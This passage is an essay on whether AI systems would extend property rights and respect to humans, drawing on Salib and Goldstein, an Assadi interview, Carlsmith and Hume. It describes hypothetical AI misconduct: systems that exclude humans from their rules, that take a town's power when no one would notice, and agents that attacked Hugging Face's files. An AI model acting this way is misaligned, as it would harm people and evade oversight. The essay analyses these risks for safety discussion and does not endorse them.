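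*Against Coercion* (2026) also argues that AI systems would benefit from protection against one another. It proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" under which each system would own its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and the computing resources it needs to exist. An AI system might well want a contract like this, but it could get the same protection from one that included only AI systems.

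### Rules that leave someone out

People have made rules of this kind themselves. A farmer who steals his neighbour's pig may go to prison, but he can have his own pig killed whenever he likes. Property law reliably protects the owners without protecting the pigs. Laws against cruelty give animals some protection, but Salib and Goldstein note that factory farming is legal and common, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent animal suffering.

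Filan raises the same problem in the interview. If fear of stronger beings protected weaker ones, people would spare pigs so that AI systems would later spare people, but they don't. Assadi replies that most people have never considered how AI might treat them, whereas AI systems will know that stronger systems are coming. He wonders whether his argument should make him a vegetarian again. Filan answers that people who work on AI risk have certainly thought about how AI might treat them, but his impression is that most of them aren't vegetarians either.

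Assadi's better reply is that pigs can't keep their side of a bargain. *AI welfare vs. AI rights* makes a similar point in favour of AI systems, that they have more in common with adult humans than with animals because they can communicate. People could likewise explain themselves to AI systems, and sign and keep contracts with them. An AI system would therefore have a reason to include people in its rules, whereas people have no such reason to include pigs in theirs.

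History shows that this may not be enough. American slaveholders had courts, contracts and secure ownership of land, but the law treated enslaved people as property even though they could talk, work and trade. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly being Jewish and took everything they owned. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal, as Assadi would predict. But the Inquisition carried on, because it kept the money and other people bore the cost.

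AI systems could distinguish machines from humans more easily than the Inquisition could identify secret Jews. Assadi argues that property rights covering only AI systems would be unworkable, but these examples suggest that a society can exclude a group for centuries and still function. In July 2026, the agents on the message board already had rules about one another's files while they were attacking Hugging Face's files.

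### Being nicer than Clippy

The remaining possibility is that AI systems would respect people without needing to gain from it. Carlsmith describes this attitude in an essay about being "nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is the paperclip maximiser). Killing everyone is wrong whatever the killer plans to make from the matter, but Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI risk often present people and the maximiser as differing mainly in whether they want a universe full of fun or full of paperclips. A universe that contained only the most efficient form of pleasure would also have no room for existing people.

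Carlsmith takes being nice to mean giving some weight to what others want because they want it. A nice person who woke up among peaceful aliens that used all their resources to make paperclips would mostly leave them alone, even if she could easily take over and thought paperclips were pointless. Being nice doesn't require helping everyone do whatever they want. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should satisfy all preferences equally, partly because some people are sadists.

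Liberal societies have a lot of practice at accommodating people with different goals. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips, which they store in boxes in their back gardens and living rooms. A liberal would think this no more the neighbours' business than stamp collecting or noise music. Liberalism asks people to respect certain boundaries and deal with one another on fair terms, but it doesn't require them to want the same future. It does limit what people can do at home. Nobody may torture a child in his own living room, for example, and Carlsmith would extend this ban to torturing conscious digital minds on a home computer.

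He thinks that a society with these values should probably include AI systems that have different goals, at least if the systems have moral standing and keep the peace. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett is similarly happy to include such AIs in the legal system, just as he would be happy to give human children some control over the future even if they didn't share his exact values.

An AI system with these values would have the reason missing from the example. It wouldn't compare the 10 A with anything, because the energy wasn't its own. But Carlsmith is describing how people should behave, and doesn't claim that AI systems will behave the same way. If Soares is right that such kindness came from an unusual evolutionary history, people could be kind to AI systems and get nothing in return unless developers managed to build kindness into them.

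Respect for boundaries would not guarantee a good future either. Suppose the paperclip sect works harder and cooperates better than everyone else, and ends up owning most of the galaxy without breaking any rules. Everyone else still has a lot of territory. Carlsmith thinks turning nearly everything into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from murder. He compares it to one country beating another in a race to settle empty land. In an even bleaker case, everyone's property is safe but love, joy and consciousness have disappeared.

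### Could such different persons share a territory?

Liberal rules have so far applied to people with one body each, who sleep, grow old and take many years to raise a child. It is doubtful whether the same rules could keep the peace between persons with very different natures. Prison works because a burglar in a cell can't break into houses. If a court switched off one copy of an AI system that had committed a crime, thousands of others might keep running. *Against Coercion* leaves open how to tell digital agents apart when they can be copied. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights from AI systems, which suggests that humans and AI systems couldn't live under exactly the same rules. Each group might see the other's privileges as unfair.

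A difference in power may matter even more. In the eighteenth century, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist or make us regret harming them. He said that we ought to treat them gently out of humanity, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. If very powerful AI systems reasoned like Hume, people would be the weak creatures, with no claim to justice or property, and would have to rely on the machines to be gentle.

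But differences between AI systems and people can also make peace easier. Owls and hawks can hunt in the same wood because owls hunt mostly at night and hawks by day. AI systems don't need food or schools, and people don't need specialised chips. The two groups would compete mainly for land and energy, and if both were plentiful, they would have few reasons to fight. The doubt is a good reason to write new rules carefully, but it doesn't show that coexistence is impossible.

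### A shared goal or a substitute for one?

Two AI systems might both leave a town's power station alone, one because theft would frighten its trading partners and the other because the station belongs to the town. They would behave the same way as long as theft was risky. If each then found a way to take the power without any other system noticing, only the first would take it.

For the first system, respect for the rules substitutes for a shared goal. It has the same kind of self-directed goal as the townspeople, "that my property be safe", and one set of laws happens to serve them all. Unlike merging utility functions, this doesn't require anyone to want anything new. The second system shares a final goal with people who respect boundaries for their own sake, but the goal is narrow. The system might leave the station alone and still not care if the town later died out for some other reason.

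The proposals of Salib and Goldstein and of Assadi need only the first kind of system, which makes them easier to carry out than any plan to give machines human values. People already trade this way when they buy bread from a baker who doesn't care about them. Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers had little property and could kill a good hunter who refused to share, so respect for property seems to have spread because it was useful rather than because it was innate. AI systems might adopt it for the same reason.

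Trade and rights therefore seem worth trying for AI systems about as powerful as humans, especially if both sides would otherwise expect an attack. They would help people much less if those people had nothing left to sell and no way to fight back. People in that position would need AI systems of the second kind, and a contract can't turn the first kind into the second.
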